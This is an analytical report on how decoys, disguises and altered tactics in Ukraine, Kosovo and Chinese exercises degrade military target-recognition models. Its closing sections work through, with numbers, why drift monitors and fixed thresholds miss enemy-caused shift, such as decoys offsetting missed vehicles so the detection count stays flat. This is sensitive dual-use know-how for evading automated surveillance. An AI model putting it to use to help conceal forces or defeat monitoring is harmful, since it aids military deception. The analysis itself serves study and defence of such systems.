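The closest evidence comes from a drone experiment by Wang and colleagues, whose detectors had to tell a metal tank and missile vehicle from plastic versions. The researchers expected polarised light to help separate metal targets from non-metallic decoys. They don't report how often the combined system mistook plastic for metal, but its average precision of 89.9% suggests that it told the two materials apart fairly well. A system that found every object but guessed the material at random would be right about half the time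 on those four classes. Even with perfect results for the fifth class, a jeep, its average precision would be about 60%.

The detectors may have told the plastic vehicles from the metal ones by size rather than material. In the polarisation images, the plastic tank covered about 18% less area than the metal one, and the plastic missile vehicle about 14% less. All the vehicles were scale models, and the detectors had trained on labelled images of the plastic versions, whereas an army would have no such images of a new decoy.

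*Potential application of visible passive imaging polarimetry* (2005) isolated the effect of material better by comparing steel with wood, ceramic and cardboard that had the same paint, colour and surface structure. It found that polarised visible light could help to distinguish them, which suggests that matching paint doesn't make a cardboard decoy optically identical to steel. The paper doesn't give the error rate of a modern detector looking at a whole vehicle from a moving drone.

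In *A real-time UAS hyperspectral anomaly detection system*, Watson, Conroy and colleagues (2026) flew a camera that records hundreds of narrow colour bands 40 metres above an inflatable tank on a university lawn. Their software uses no examples of tanks and marks the pixels whose spectra are most improbable compared with the rest of the scene. The inflatable tank stood out clearly, but so did traffic cones, drainage grates and the team's canopy, and a real tank might have too. The close-up also showed the extension cord that powered the tank's inflator, which would have been a better clue to an alert analyst that the tank was a decoy than its spectrum was.

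There is even less evidence for thermal and radar images. Wang and colleagues' thermal results don't show how well a heated, full-size dummy imitates a vehicle that has just been driven. Claims that inflatable equipment deceives these sensors therefore rest mostly on what manufacturers and soldiers report.

### Pilots and drone crews

NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo provides a baseline from before armies used learned recognition models. Pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet (4,600 metres) to avoid Yugoslav air defences, so they had to identify tanks and guns from that height. In September 1999 NATO announced that its aircraft had hit 93 tanks. In May 2000 Newsweek reported that an unpublished US Air Force investigation had found only 14 destroyed. According to the magazine, Yugoslav forces built fake guns from logs and old truck wheels, and NATO aircraft repeatedly bombed a fake bridge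 made of plastic sheeting.

Decoys in Kosovo deceived both pilots and the analysts who assessed their strikes. But the gap between the 93 tanks NATO reported hit and the 14 wrecks investigators found can't be used to count the decoys, because two pilots can report the same tank and an army can tow away its wrecks before investigators arrive. NATO also stood by its higher figure.

Both sides in Ukraine have used the same trick with better materials. Forces News describes a Russian video in which a drone homes in on what appears to be a Ukrainian M270 rocket launcher but was reportedly one of Talanov's inflatables. If that is right, the drone's crew mistook it for a real launcher, and perhaps the officials who publicised the strike did too. The account comes from Talanov, who designed the decoy, and includes no mention of recognition software.

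Two US Army officers assigned to support Ukraine, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, describe a more elaborate deception in an essay for the Modern War Institute. Ukrainian units build imitation Patriot air defence batteries from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. A team stays nearby to move the fake radar and launchers, and its activity after a strike helps persuade the Russians that they hit something valuable. In the essay's opening scene, satellite intelligence on radio emissions leads a Russian drone crew to a supposed battery, and a strike destroys its radar. Russian bloggers later notice that video of the strike shows a non-standard generator and interceptor missiles that appear to be made of wood.

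The scene involves a deceived drone crew and a team of analysts, but no learned model. As evidence that decoys have succeeded more widely, Alexander and Burlison point out that Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots. Decoys could explain that discrepancy, but so could exaggeration or counting one damaged launcher as a whole system.

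*Без права на ошибку* (2026), a report in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, describes a Russian drone operator who sees heat signatures, the silhouette of an armoured vehicle and antenna masts on a screen, and knows that only two of the targets are real. The others are heat lures, false transmitters and a mock-up of plywood and canvas. In this account the operator recognises the decoys, but a state newspaper has little reason to publish cases in which operators were fooled.

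*Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of decoys, mostly from China. Customs records list them as aircraft, tanks, air defence systems and artillery, but the data platform Import Genius inferred from the customs code that they were made of plastic sheeting. Brüggmann writes that such decoys can now imitate heat and radio emissions, deceive radar and lure Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. Forces News describes Chinese decoys as not very convincing, but its article is built around a rival designer. Neither source gives the share of decoys that Ukrainian crews or software mistook for real equipment.

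### Dots on a radar screen

Aerial decoys, which defeat conventional radar, have had a more measurable effect. The Associated Press' November 2024 investigation *Operation False Target* found that Russia planned from late 2022 to mix unarmed drones with its armed Shaheds. By November 2024, one factory was making about 40 decoys and ten armed drones a day, according to a person familiar with the production. That person and a Ukrainian electronics expert both estimated that decoys made up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine.

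*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) names two types of decoy drone, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens that makes their radar signature resemble a Shahed's closely enough for defenders to treat them as a threat. A Ukrainian air force spokesman told the Associated Press that an incoming drone is "just a point on the radar", with a speed, direction and altitude. A Ukrainian soldier who shoots drones down with portable missiles said he couldn't tell the types apart in the sky. The spokesman was describing the limits of a radar display and the soldier those of human eyesight, and neither mentioned a learned model.

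Ukraine's air defenders know that most of the Russian drones may be harmless decoys, but they don't know which ones. Suppose one in five is armed, and each armed drone that gets through causes $500,000 of damage. Letting an unidentified drone pass then costs $100,000 on average. On cost alone, that justifies using a $2,500 interceptor drone but not a million-dollar missile. Maurin puts the price of a Russian decoy below $10,000 and says Ukraine developed cheaper interceptors because Western missiles cost so much more than the decoys.

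In January 2025, at a command post near Pokrovsk, Maurin made a false radio call for help from a trench whose status was uncertain. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out to check. He later founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, and argues that armies should aim them at the enemy's whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. The radio call deceived people, however, and he calls the effect on automated classifiers a proposal, not an observed result.

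### Mannequins and a dummy launcher

Russian troops have also used decoys that imitate people. Lenta.ru's *Офицер рассказал о помогшем продвижению российских войск трюке с манекенами в камуфляже* (2026) reports an officer's claim that soldiers took camouflaged mannequins into the town of Kostiantynivka and that the trick helped them advance. The officer is describing his own side's success, and his claim doesn't show that any recognition model was involved.

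In November, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported that Russian forces had placed mannequins in military gear along roads in occupied territory to imitate the small teams that shoot down drones. Analysts at Exilenova+, the Telegram channel that published the footage, thought this was "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones" that find and attack targets by themselves.

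That is an inference from photographs. It is plausible because a human figure is easy to copy and most general detectors have a "person" class. But a mannequin can also deceive a pilot with a poor video link, and Ukrainian drone units had been hunting real teams of this kind since at least May. The Russians may have wanted to draw attacks away from those teams, or to make a road look better defended than it was. The report doesn't include a case in which a drone, with or without AI, attacked a mannequin.

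The dummy launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found in late 2026 is better documented, but it was meant to fool human observers. In Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, published on 2 December, the brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, explains that Ukrainian drone crews search for the source when Russian artillery fires. Russian forces place a dummy Kozerog launcher where the crews will easily find it and keep the real weapon nearby under much better camouflage. This time the crews recognised the dummy. The account comes from the unit that recognised it and doesn't cover dummies that other crews may have attacked.

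Falin's second example would be harder for a model. Russian troops had disguised a damaged tank as the one that had just fired, and hidden the working tank in a separate shelter. A recognition model that labelled the damaged tank "tank" would be correct on any normal test set, but the strike would be wasted because the commander wanted to hit a tank that could shoot. Recognizing shapes more accurately would not help, although a thermal camera might show that the gun and engine were cold.

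### An ambush at Zhurihe

Only the account of the Chinese exercise lists AI-assisted targeting among the things that decoys deceived. Defense One describes a night battle at the Zhurihe training grounds in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force fired on what it took to be the Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it in waves. When Blue's guns began moving to new positions, exercise control called a halt and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

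The Red commander said afterwards that he had spread decoy guns over the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. By his account, these misled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, so Blue wasted shells on false targets and revealed the position of its own guns by firing.

This account is limited evidence about recognition models. The commander had a strong incentive to credit his own plan, and his explanation doesn't separate what the software reported from what Blue's officers decided. A model could have labelled plywood guns as artillery with 95% confidence, or flagged a few doubtful objects that officers under time pressure chose to shell. The account doesn't describe the model or give its precision or recall. Exercises can also favour a tidy lesson, and the lesson here fits China's wider interest in deceiving enemy AI.

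China also trains people to recognise decoys. Defense One reports that an air force drone regiment added a mix of real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023, so its pilots had to tell them apart. If the regiment recorded each pilot's answers and ran a model on the same video, such a drill could produce the figures missing from public research.

### Is a medium-quality decoy good enough?

Alexander and Burlison argue that an imperfect decoy is usually good enough. Jamming and air defences have pushed both armies in Ukraine towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video, and from altitude a painted wooden decoy can look identical to real equipment. The decoy is also useful even if it fools the enemy only briefly. If the enemy needs an hour to expose it, the real battery has had an hour to fire or move. They add that processing power, production and trained staff would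 be limited even in a war between major powers, so trying to perfect a decoy may waste money.

Low image resolution can help a decoy pass for a real target. In the same drone's image, a two-metre generator 500 metres away would be about two pixels wide. A detail 10 cm across would fill a pixel only at about 55 metres, when an attack drone is in the last seconds of its approach.

The first of two main objections is that cheap decoys are useless against modern reconnaissance that outperforms Russia's in Ukraine. Some critics dismiss them on these grounds, and Alexander and Burlison, both officers, accept that certain conflicts will call for decoys of very high quality. A sharper camera or a second sensor can expose a decoy that fools a cheap drone. The plywood Patriot radar might pass in visible light but be exposed at once by a receiver that detects radar transmissions. Ukrainian crews reduce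 that risk by strictly limiting the emissions of their real batteries, so a lack of emissions doesn't identify the fake.

Maurin raises the other objection, that an imitation may work the first few times it appears, but a system trained on confirmed examples of it will label it a decoy. He treats both effects as hypotheses. If he is right, factory-made decoys could be particularly easy to learn, because hundreds of identical inflatables give the enemy hundreds of examples of the same shape. Decoys that soldiers build from scrap vary more and might be harder to learn, even if each one looks less convincing to a person.

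Alexander and Burlison argue that the spread of weapons with automatic threat recognition is another reason to buy medium-quality decoys. This is the least supported part of their case, since their evidence concerns Russian crews and analysts. They also suggest that decoys could protect American air defences in the Middle East, reasoning that Russia shares intelligence with Iran and that decoys have already deceived Russian intelligence in Ukraine. They cite Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, to show how valuable those defences are, but they describe no decoy, American or Iranian, that deceived anyone in the campaign.

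A poor decoy may still be useful after the enemy has learned to recognise it. Talanov points out that a drone operator who knows there are decoys around will begin to doubt other targets, especially if the decoys keep moving. A model can develop a similar problem if training it hard to reject decoys makes it reject real launchers too. Suppose it now reports 12 of the 60 decoys (20%) as launchers, but only 12 of the 20 real launchers (60%). Half of its 24 reports are correct, up from 27%, but it misses eight launchers instead of two.

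## How can changed tactics degrade a model when the equipment looks the same?

An army can make an enemy's target recognition model less useful without changing the look of any vehicle. It can carry fuel in vans instead of trucks, drive at night or on back roads, or send soldiers forward on motorcycles. These choices change the data the model receives by changing which objects carry out a task, where and when they appear, and how they move. Russian forces in Ukraine have done all of this since 2025. But nearly every account says they were trying to survive drones in general, most of which have human pilots. No account measures how a model performed.

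### A red Toyota and a white van

In DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, Schuyler Moore, then US Central Command's chief technology officer, imagined an enemy who changes cars every day. "Your model may be really good at looking for a red Toyota," she said, but now it has to find a white van and a black pickup truck, and it may not have had enough training on them. All three vehicles are ordinary and undisguised.

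This is a change in class frequency. A model's overall recall is an average over the types of target:

R = Σ sₖrₖ

A model's overall recall is Σₖ sₖrₖ, where sₖ is the share of targets that belong to type k and rₖ is the model's recall for that type. Suppose the model finds 90% of the enemy's Toyotas, 60% of its vans and 40% of its pickups. If Toyotas make up 80% of the enemy's vehicles and the other two types 10% each, overall recall is 82%. If the enemy cuts Toyotas to 10% and divides the rest equally between vans and pickups, overall recall drops to 54%, even though the model recognises each type as well as it did before.

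An enemy that doesn't know these recall figures could just as easily move its cargo into a vehicle type the model recognises better, unless the enemy notices which vehicles come back.

### When a civilian car becomes a target

Painting zebra stripes on a military truck doesn't change its correct label. But a private car carrying army petrol in its boot becomes a target because of how it is used. (Broadly, the laws of war allow an attack on a civilian vehicle only while it serves a military purpose.) From the air, it looks exactly like the same car on a shopping trip. When an adversary starts using private cars this way, P(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, changes.

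Suppose 1,000 white vans use a road and 20 of them carry fuel for the army. A perfect van detector can report all 1,000 as targets, with a precision of 2%, or none, with a recall of zero. More images of vans won't help, but information about where each van loaded its cargo might.

Russia appears to have made this kind of switch in June 2026. Militarnyi's *Russians Use Civilian Cars to Deliver Fuel to Frontline Troops* (2026) describes a video in which a man says that private cars from Dagestan are taking a tonne of petrol in jerry cans to units in occupied Tokmak. Khomenko's *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones* cites a report by the monitoring project Krymskyi Veter that a Russian command had ordered wider use of civilian vehicles to carry fuel towards Crimea.

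Other cases are closer to camouflage. Krymskyi Veter also reported a Ural army truck painted blue and altered to resemble a civilian dump truck, though it kept its military number plates. *Radical Masking* (Dubovyk, 2026) reports a Ukrainian navy spokesman's claim that Russia was disguising fuel trucks as milk and food lorries. In the fuller quotation carried by BlackSeaNews, the spokesman says that Russians were building false bodies over fuel trucks, and that there was information they had also begun to use real food transporters. A model could learn to recognise a false body, but a real milk tanker looks the same whether it carries petrol or milk. By July, Radio Svoboda was reporting fuel in vehicles with emergency service markings.

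All these accounts attribute the disguises to Ukrainian drone strikes. Some of the drones on these roads were Hornets, which have recognition software, so the disguises may have affected a model. But the Russians seem to have been worried about human observers. *Russian Forces Disguise Military Vehicles as Civilian Trucks Near Crimea Supply Routes* (Litnarovych, 2026) relays a claim by the Atesh partisan movement that soldiers were looking for old civilian number plates to put on army vehicles. A plate is about 50 cm wide, less than one pixel in the earlier example of a drone 500 metres away, so it is more likely to deceive someone standing by the road.

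Atesh, which opposes the Russian occupation, said the trick wouldn't fool anyone, because a white UAZ Patriot, a Russian off-road car, has no innocent reason to be near the front line. The disguise also needs civilian traffic to blend into. The Institute for the Study of War reports that on 21 May the Russian-installed governor of the occupied Kherson region restricted civilian trucks on a highway to Crimea. If 100 military trucks share a road with 900 civilian ones, a randomly chosen truck has a 10% chance of being military. If a restriction removes 800 of the civilian trucks, the chance rises to 50%, whatever colour the trucks are. That might be one reason to use private cars instead, though none of these accounts suggests it.

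In November 2026, the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported a similar claim by Russia's Defence Ministry that Ukrainian drone crews use civilian cars as cover because they expect Russian troops not to fire towards them. If this is true, the crews are exploiting soldiers' restraint, and the tactic would work even against a model that recognised every car correctly.

### A different road, hour or kind of weather

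A network can also use a target's surroundings as evidence, as the one in Shaya's radar experiment did. Suppose a truck's appearance adds 0.8 to a model's log-odds that it is military, and a supply highway full of similar trucks adds another 0.7. The total of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 82%. If the same truck is on a farm track, where the training images showed mostly tractors, its appearance still adds 0.8, but the surroundings might subtract 1.2. The total is then −0.4, the probability is 40%, and with a threshold of 0.5 the software discards the detection.

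Russian commanders rerouted convoys away from the most vulnerable highways, and some added mobile gun teams as escorts, according to *Ukraine's Drones Force Russian Convoys To Ride With Gun Trucks* (Axe, 2026). The new routes may have put trucks in settings that were rare in the training data. It is at least as likely that fewer drones flew over those routes, in which case trucks would have gone undetected because no camera filmed them, not because the model failed. The escorts might even make a convoy easier to identify, since civilian trucks rarely travel with machine guns.

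Weather affects the image more directly. In fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls roughly as

C = C₀e^(−3d/V)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air, d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 1,000 metres, a truck 500 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast. With 250 metres it keeps a quarter of one per cent, and no amount of training will recover it.

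An enemy can lower a model's recall by changing only when it moves. Suppose there is fog for one hour in ten, and the model's recall is 80% in clear air and 20% in fog. If the enemy moves at random times, overall recall is 74%. If it waits for fog and makes 80% of its journeys then, recall falls to 32%. The weather over the year is the same as when the developers tested the model, so this adversary-induced shift comes entirely from the enemy's timing.

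Forces News' *Masquerade warfare and barefoot infantry* reports that Russian troops around Pokrovsk and Kupiansk used fog, bad weather and darkness to mask their heat and interfere with drones' optics. *Russia gains ground in Ukraine with new battlefield tactics* (Arnold, 2025) describes stealthy night operations replacing large tank convoys. Fog hides soldiers from drone pilots as well as from software, and neither article says Russia adopted these tactics because of automated recognition. Forces News also mentions reports that soldiers attacked in civilian clothes, a war crime called perfidy. A model could still label them correctly as "person", but one that had to separate soldiers from civilians would have lost its main cue, the uniform.

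### Motorcycles and groups of two or three

Many detectors process one frame at a time, so speed affects them only if it blurs the image. But software often links detections from successive frames into a track, and may require several linked detections before it alerts anyone. A simple tracker links two boxes if they overlap. At 60 km/h and five frames a second, a vehicle moves 3.3 metres between frames. The boxes around a seven-metre truck still overlap by more than half their length, but those around a two-metre motorcycle don't overlap at all. Better trackers predict an object's next position, but the prediction fails when the rider swerves.

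A change from armoured vehicles to motorcycles alters both how often each target class appears and how targets move. *21st-Century Dragoons* (Frontelligence, 2025) uses intercepted Russian documents and interviews to describe the new motorcycle units. A typical group had six to eight motorcycles and six to 16 soldiers. Motorcycles are fast, low and easy to hide in a small building, and electric ones are quieter and harder to find with a thermal camera.

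Those properties could all hurt a recognition model, but the motives Frontelligence gives are artillery, fast piloted drones and a shortage of armour. The riders' equipment fits these motives, since each group was supposed to carry two or three jammers, which interrupt the link between a drone and its pilot but don't stop software from recognising a motorcycle. In a report carried by Odessa Journal (2025), the Institute for the Study of War also judged that Russia probably wanted motorcycles to offset Ukraine's drones. Viktor Taran, head of a Ukrainian training centre for drone operators, mentions the motorcycles' low thermal and visual profiles but sees their use mainly as a reaction to shortages. A Ukrainian military spokesman quoted in Ukrinform's *Trehubov* likewise partly attributed the use of small, lightly equipped groups to the loss of heavy equipment.

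The equipment sometimes changed too. Gheorghescu's *The New Light Cavalry of The 21st Century* shows motorcycles fitted with metal anti-drone cages, which would also change the motorcycles' outline.

Small groups on foot create a different problem. If a model finds each soldier with probability r, independently of the others, it finds at least one member of a group of n with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

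A model with 30% recall for individual soldiers, regardless of group size, finds at least one soldier in 97% of ten-man groups but in only 51% of two-man groups. In practice, the difference is smaller because soldiers who walk together share the same light and trees.

The Institute for the Study of War describes infiltration by one to three infantrymen as Russia's main form of attack since 2025. It attributes the dispersal of both armies to the "kill zone", a belt reaching 15 to 25 km from the front line where drones endanger anyone who moves. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian officer* (2026) estimated that 60–70% of infiltrators die before reaching the line of contact, but the estimate doesn't distinguish soldiers found by software from those found by a pilot.

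### Eight Marines and a robot

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre recounts a better-documented case of behaviour defeating a detector. It happened in a test of a system from Squad X, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, and Scharre heard about it from Phil Root, who managed the programme. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes experiments in which ground and air robots with cameras, radar and electronic sensors scouted for infantry squads.

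According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines spent six days walking in front of a robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch it undetected. Business Insider adds that the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of himself. The robot detected none of the eight.

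Scharre's explanation is that the algorithm had learned to detect people walking. The somersaults are the only clear test of this, because those Marines presumably looked as they had all week and changed only their posture and movement. The Marines who used the box and the tree hid or disguised their bodies, which is closer to camouflage. The Marines had also spent six days with the robot and knew what it was meant to detect, which an enemy usually would not know.

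Eight attempts, all undetected, are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. If the attempts had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. They weren't independent, since at least four of the Marines worked in pairs, and the Marines chose methods they thought would work. Task & Purpose doesn't report how often the robot detected ordinary walkers that day, so there is no baseline. Scharre said that the test did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is even weaker evidence about 2026. It is a historical example of how a detector can fail on behaviour missing from its training data.

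### Chinese writing on "counter-AI warfare"

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has written about exploiting this weakness. In a November 2025 article for Defense One, Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham describe a body of work on "counter-AI warfare". In May 2025 the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, argued that the surest way to defeat an enemy's AI is to attack its data, algorithms and computing power at once. Attacks on data include false sensor signals and corrupted training examples. Attacks on algorithms use inputs that exploit a model's weak points, and attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise.

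In commentary, PLA analysts urge planners to study how enemy algorithms make decisions, then manoeuvre in unexpected ways to break the patterns those systems have learned. For instance, if a model has learned that artillery moves straight after firing, a battery might wait, or move earlier than expected.

Changing tactics to mislead a recognition model is a sound idea, but it has drawbacks. A battery that waits after firing is easier for ordinary artillery to hit, and units that move unpredictably are harder for their own side to coordinate. Unusual movement might also get past a classifier trained on familiar patterns, only to be flagged by software that looks for anomalies.

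Singer and Graham write that the PLA is already putting its ideas into practice, but their examples are drills with real and fake targets and the exercise in which a commander said his decoys had misled AI-assisted targeting. They describe no trial in which unexpected manoeuvre lowered a model's recall. They also list Chinese companies that sell camouflage, decoys and jammers, but the fact that a product is on sale is weak evidence that it works against a particular model.

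There are other reasons not to treat the doctrine as a proven capability. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) argues that China uses AI and computer wargames as a substitute for the combat experience its forces lack. A manoeuvre that defeats a simulated model may succeed only because of how programmers built the simulation. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found that most of the PLA's requests for AI for command, surveillance and targeting had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. This is only indirect evidence, because the requests concern China's own AI more than its means of defeating other countries' AI, but it is consistent with a military that is still finding out what works.

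## Why do fixed monitoring thresholds miss enemy-caused shift?

Fixed monitoring thresholds often miss enemy-caused shift because the usual statistics average over all of a model's data, while an enemy changes only the small part that shows its own equipment. The number of detections may also stay the same if the model misses more real vehicles but accepts more decoys. A fixed threshold can still catch an abrupt change that affects most images, such as a new camera or the first snow. It can also catch some of an enemy's changes if the monitor tracks a more suitable statistic, such as how often two different sensors disagree.

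### What monitors measure

Suppose software cuts 10,000 small images (crops) out of a day's drone video, and a target recognition model classifies each one. Fifty crops show enemy vehicles, and the model finds 45 of them, so its recall is 90%. The unit running the model has no ground truth, so it doesn't know how many crops show enemy vehicles or what the recall is. Its monitor can use only the crops and the model's output.

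The simplest statistic is the detection count, here 45 a day. Another is the mean confidence score of those detections. Other statistics ignore the model's decisions and compare the inputs. Software turns each crop into numerical features and measures the distance between today's distribution and the one from a reference period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes all the features together and checks whether images from the same period resemble one another more than images from different periods do. The population stability index (PSI) sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up

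Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of reference values in bin i and pᵢ is the share of current values.

A fixed threshold is usually a few standard deviations from the statistic's reference mean. If the daily values follow a normal distribution, thresholds three standard deviations above and below the mean produce a false alert about once a year, and thresholds at two standard deviations produce one about every three weeks. Some fields use rules of thumb instead. Banks, for example, commonly treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, but Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that such rules have no theoretical basis or known error rates.

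The detector's confidence threshold is fixed too. Developers commonly choose the value that gives the best F1 score, which balances precision and recall, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). But the same value gives different precision and recall when blur, noise or fog changes the images, as *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) emphasises. A threshold of 0.5 can therefore stay in place for months while the share of targets that score above it changes.

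### Where a fixed threshold works

Fixed thresholds work well when most of the data change at once. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks to classify aerial scenes from one image collection, then tested them on two others. On the harder of the two, one network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They also ran eight standard tests for shift on batches of 16, 32 or 64 of the new images. Larger batches generally made detection more reliable, though one test had a high detection rate even with 16 images.

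Methods that score single images worked less well than those that use batches. At a true-positive rate of 95%, six single-image methods had false-positive rates between 83% and 88%. A monitor on a drone therefore has to collect a batch of images first, and that delay may matter if the drone is about to attack.

These results suggest that even a simple monitor would detect a damaged lens, a new sensor or a move to a different region. It would probably have detected the shift in the Air Force test, where the second sensor pointed down at a different angle. Some enemy actions are also large enough to detect. If an army replaced all its trucks with motorcycles overnight, the truck count would fall far enough to cross any sensible threshold.

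Every image in Almansour and Tonguz's shifted batches came from a new collection. But if an enemy repaints 20 vehicles in a stream of 10,000 crops, about 88% of random batches of 64 contain none of them.

### The count that stays at 45

Suppose the enemy repaints 20 of its 50 vehicles, and the model's recall for those 20 falls to 30%. The enemy also sets out 15 decoys, and the model mistakes 80% of them for real targets.

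| | Present | Reported before | Reported after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that keep their old paint | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Vehicles that the enemy repaints | 20 | 18 | 6 |
| Decoys | 0, then 15 | 0 | 12 |
| **Detection count** | | **45** | **45** |

The count hasn't moved, but only 33 of the 45 reports are now real vehicles. Recall has fallen from 90% to 66% and precision from 100% to 73%. (The example leaves out ordinary false alarms, so real precision would be lower both before and after.)

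The enemy doesn't need to know the count or balance the two changes exactly. If vehicles turn up at random, the daily count has a standard deviation of about √45, or 6.7, so alert levels at three standard deviations lie near 25 and 65. The count would be 33 without decoys and 49 with 20 of them. Neither count would normally cause an alert, although in both cases the repainting has cut the model's recall by a quarter.

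Changes can also cancel out within a single score. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) constructs data in which the contributions of separate features change but offset each other, so the prediction stays the same. For example, a truck's score might fall because a net hides its wheels and rise by the same amount because the truck has moved to a road, where the model expects trucks. A monitor that tracks only the final score would miss this shift, even though the model would be relying much more on the road.

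### Twenty vehicles among 10,000 images

A monitor that measures the distance between input distributions can miss the repainting, even though it doesn't depend on the model's decisions. Suppose the repainting moves one feature by two standard deviations, which is a lot for an individual vehicle. Only 20 of the 10,000 crops change, so the stream's mean moves by 2 × 20/10,000, or 0.004 standard deviations. That is less than half the standard error of a daily mean, which is 1/√10,000, or 0.01 standard deviations.

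Averaging over n days divides the standard error by √n. The 0.004 change equals three standard errors when 0.03/√n = 0.004, which takes about 56 days. The chance of an alert is then about one half, because random error is as likely to put the measured mean below the threshold as above it. Reaching a 90% chance takes about 115 days.

This assumes that the unit knows the reference mean exactly. If it estimated the mean from two weeks of data, the estimate has a standard error of 0.0027, which collecting more data afterwards can't reduce. Three standard errors is about 0.008, twice the change the monitor is meant to detect, so the monitor could run for years without the expected change reaching the alert level. Detection is even harder on real streams, because weather and flight routes move the mean from day to day by much more than random sampling does.

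PSI also misses a shift this small. Moving 20 crops from one of ten equally full bins to another gives a PSI of about 0.00008, while the usual alert level is 0.2, or 2,500 times higher.

Averages can hide failures even when ground truth is available. *LFA* (2026), a paper on monitoring the detectors in self-driving cars, does not train its monitor on per-frame mean average precision, because averaging over classes can mask individual missed objects. Instead, it labels a frame as an error if the detector misses any object.

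### Decoys with good scores, misses with none

Mean confidence should fall when a model performs poorly, but decoys can keep it high. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, studied radar images of targets and of "confusers", objects outside the model's list of targets. They write that networks are so overconfident about unfamiliar objects that their outputs for targets and confusers look indistinguishable. To address this, they train many networks to respond weakly to a few known confusers, average the results, and reject any object that produces a weak response. The cut-off for a weak response again comes from test data. An enemy's decoys, built to resemble the listed targets, would presumably be harder to separate from them than the study's confusers, which were just other objects.

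The monitor described earlier has a reference mean of 0.71 and an alert level of 0.59. After the repainting, the 27 vehicles in old paint still average 0.71. If the six repainted vehicles that the model reports average 0.60 and the 12 decoys average 0.80, the mean over all 45 detections is 0.72, slightly higher than before. The 14 repainted vehicles that the model misses would have lowered the average, but the software discards detections below the confidence threshold, so the average excludes their scores.

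A unit could keep low-scoring detections, but an object the model misses completely may not produce even a weak one. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured how well monitors recognise such failures in a detector for self-driving cars that uses laser measurements of the surroundings. In 918 of 6,019 test frames, the detector missed at least one vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian ahead of the car. A monitor that flagged frames whose top detection score was low did worse than chance. Given one frame with a miss and one without, it ranked the pair correctly 43.6% of the time. This is probably because crowded frames contain more objects to miss but also more that are easy to detect, which raises the top score.

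The best monitor tested used activity inside the network over four successive frames, and ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly. To catch 80% of the frames with misses, it also had to flag half of the frames without them. In that test set, this comes to about 730 correct alerts and 2,560 false ones. Knowing that the network is performing poorly is useful, but few units could investigate so many alerts.

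Software can also use confidence scores to estimate precision and recall directly. Solozobov explains that this works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. When the relation between images and labels changes, the estimates become biased, usually upward, at the time the owner most needs them to be reliable.

### Change that comes slowly

Suppose the enemy repaints one vehicle every three days and takes two months to finish. A monitor that compares each week's data with the previous week's has only two or three newly repainted vehicles to detect. Solozobov notes that gradual drift can stay below detection thresholds for long periods, and a baseline that moves with the data makes this more likely.

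A baseline fixed at the start avoids that problem, because the changes from repainted vehicles add up in the comparison. However, changes from falling leaves, lower sun and new cameras add up too. After enough seasonal alerts, the owner will probably record a new baseline, and the monitor will then treat the vehicles repainted so far as normal.

The standard statistical answer to slow change is to add up small deviations. A method called CUSUM keeps a running total

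Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − p₀ − δ)

where eₜ is 1 if the model got item t wrong and 0 if it got it right, p₀ is the usual error rate, and δ is a small tolerance. It raises an alert when the total reaches a fixed level λ. In the example, the miss rate on real vehicles has risen from 10% to 34%. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 25, the total grows by an average of 0.23 per vehicle, so an alert takes about 109 vehicles. That is a little over two days' worth, if someone can find and label all of them, including the ones the model missed.

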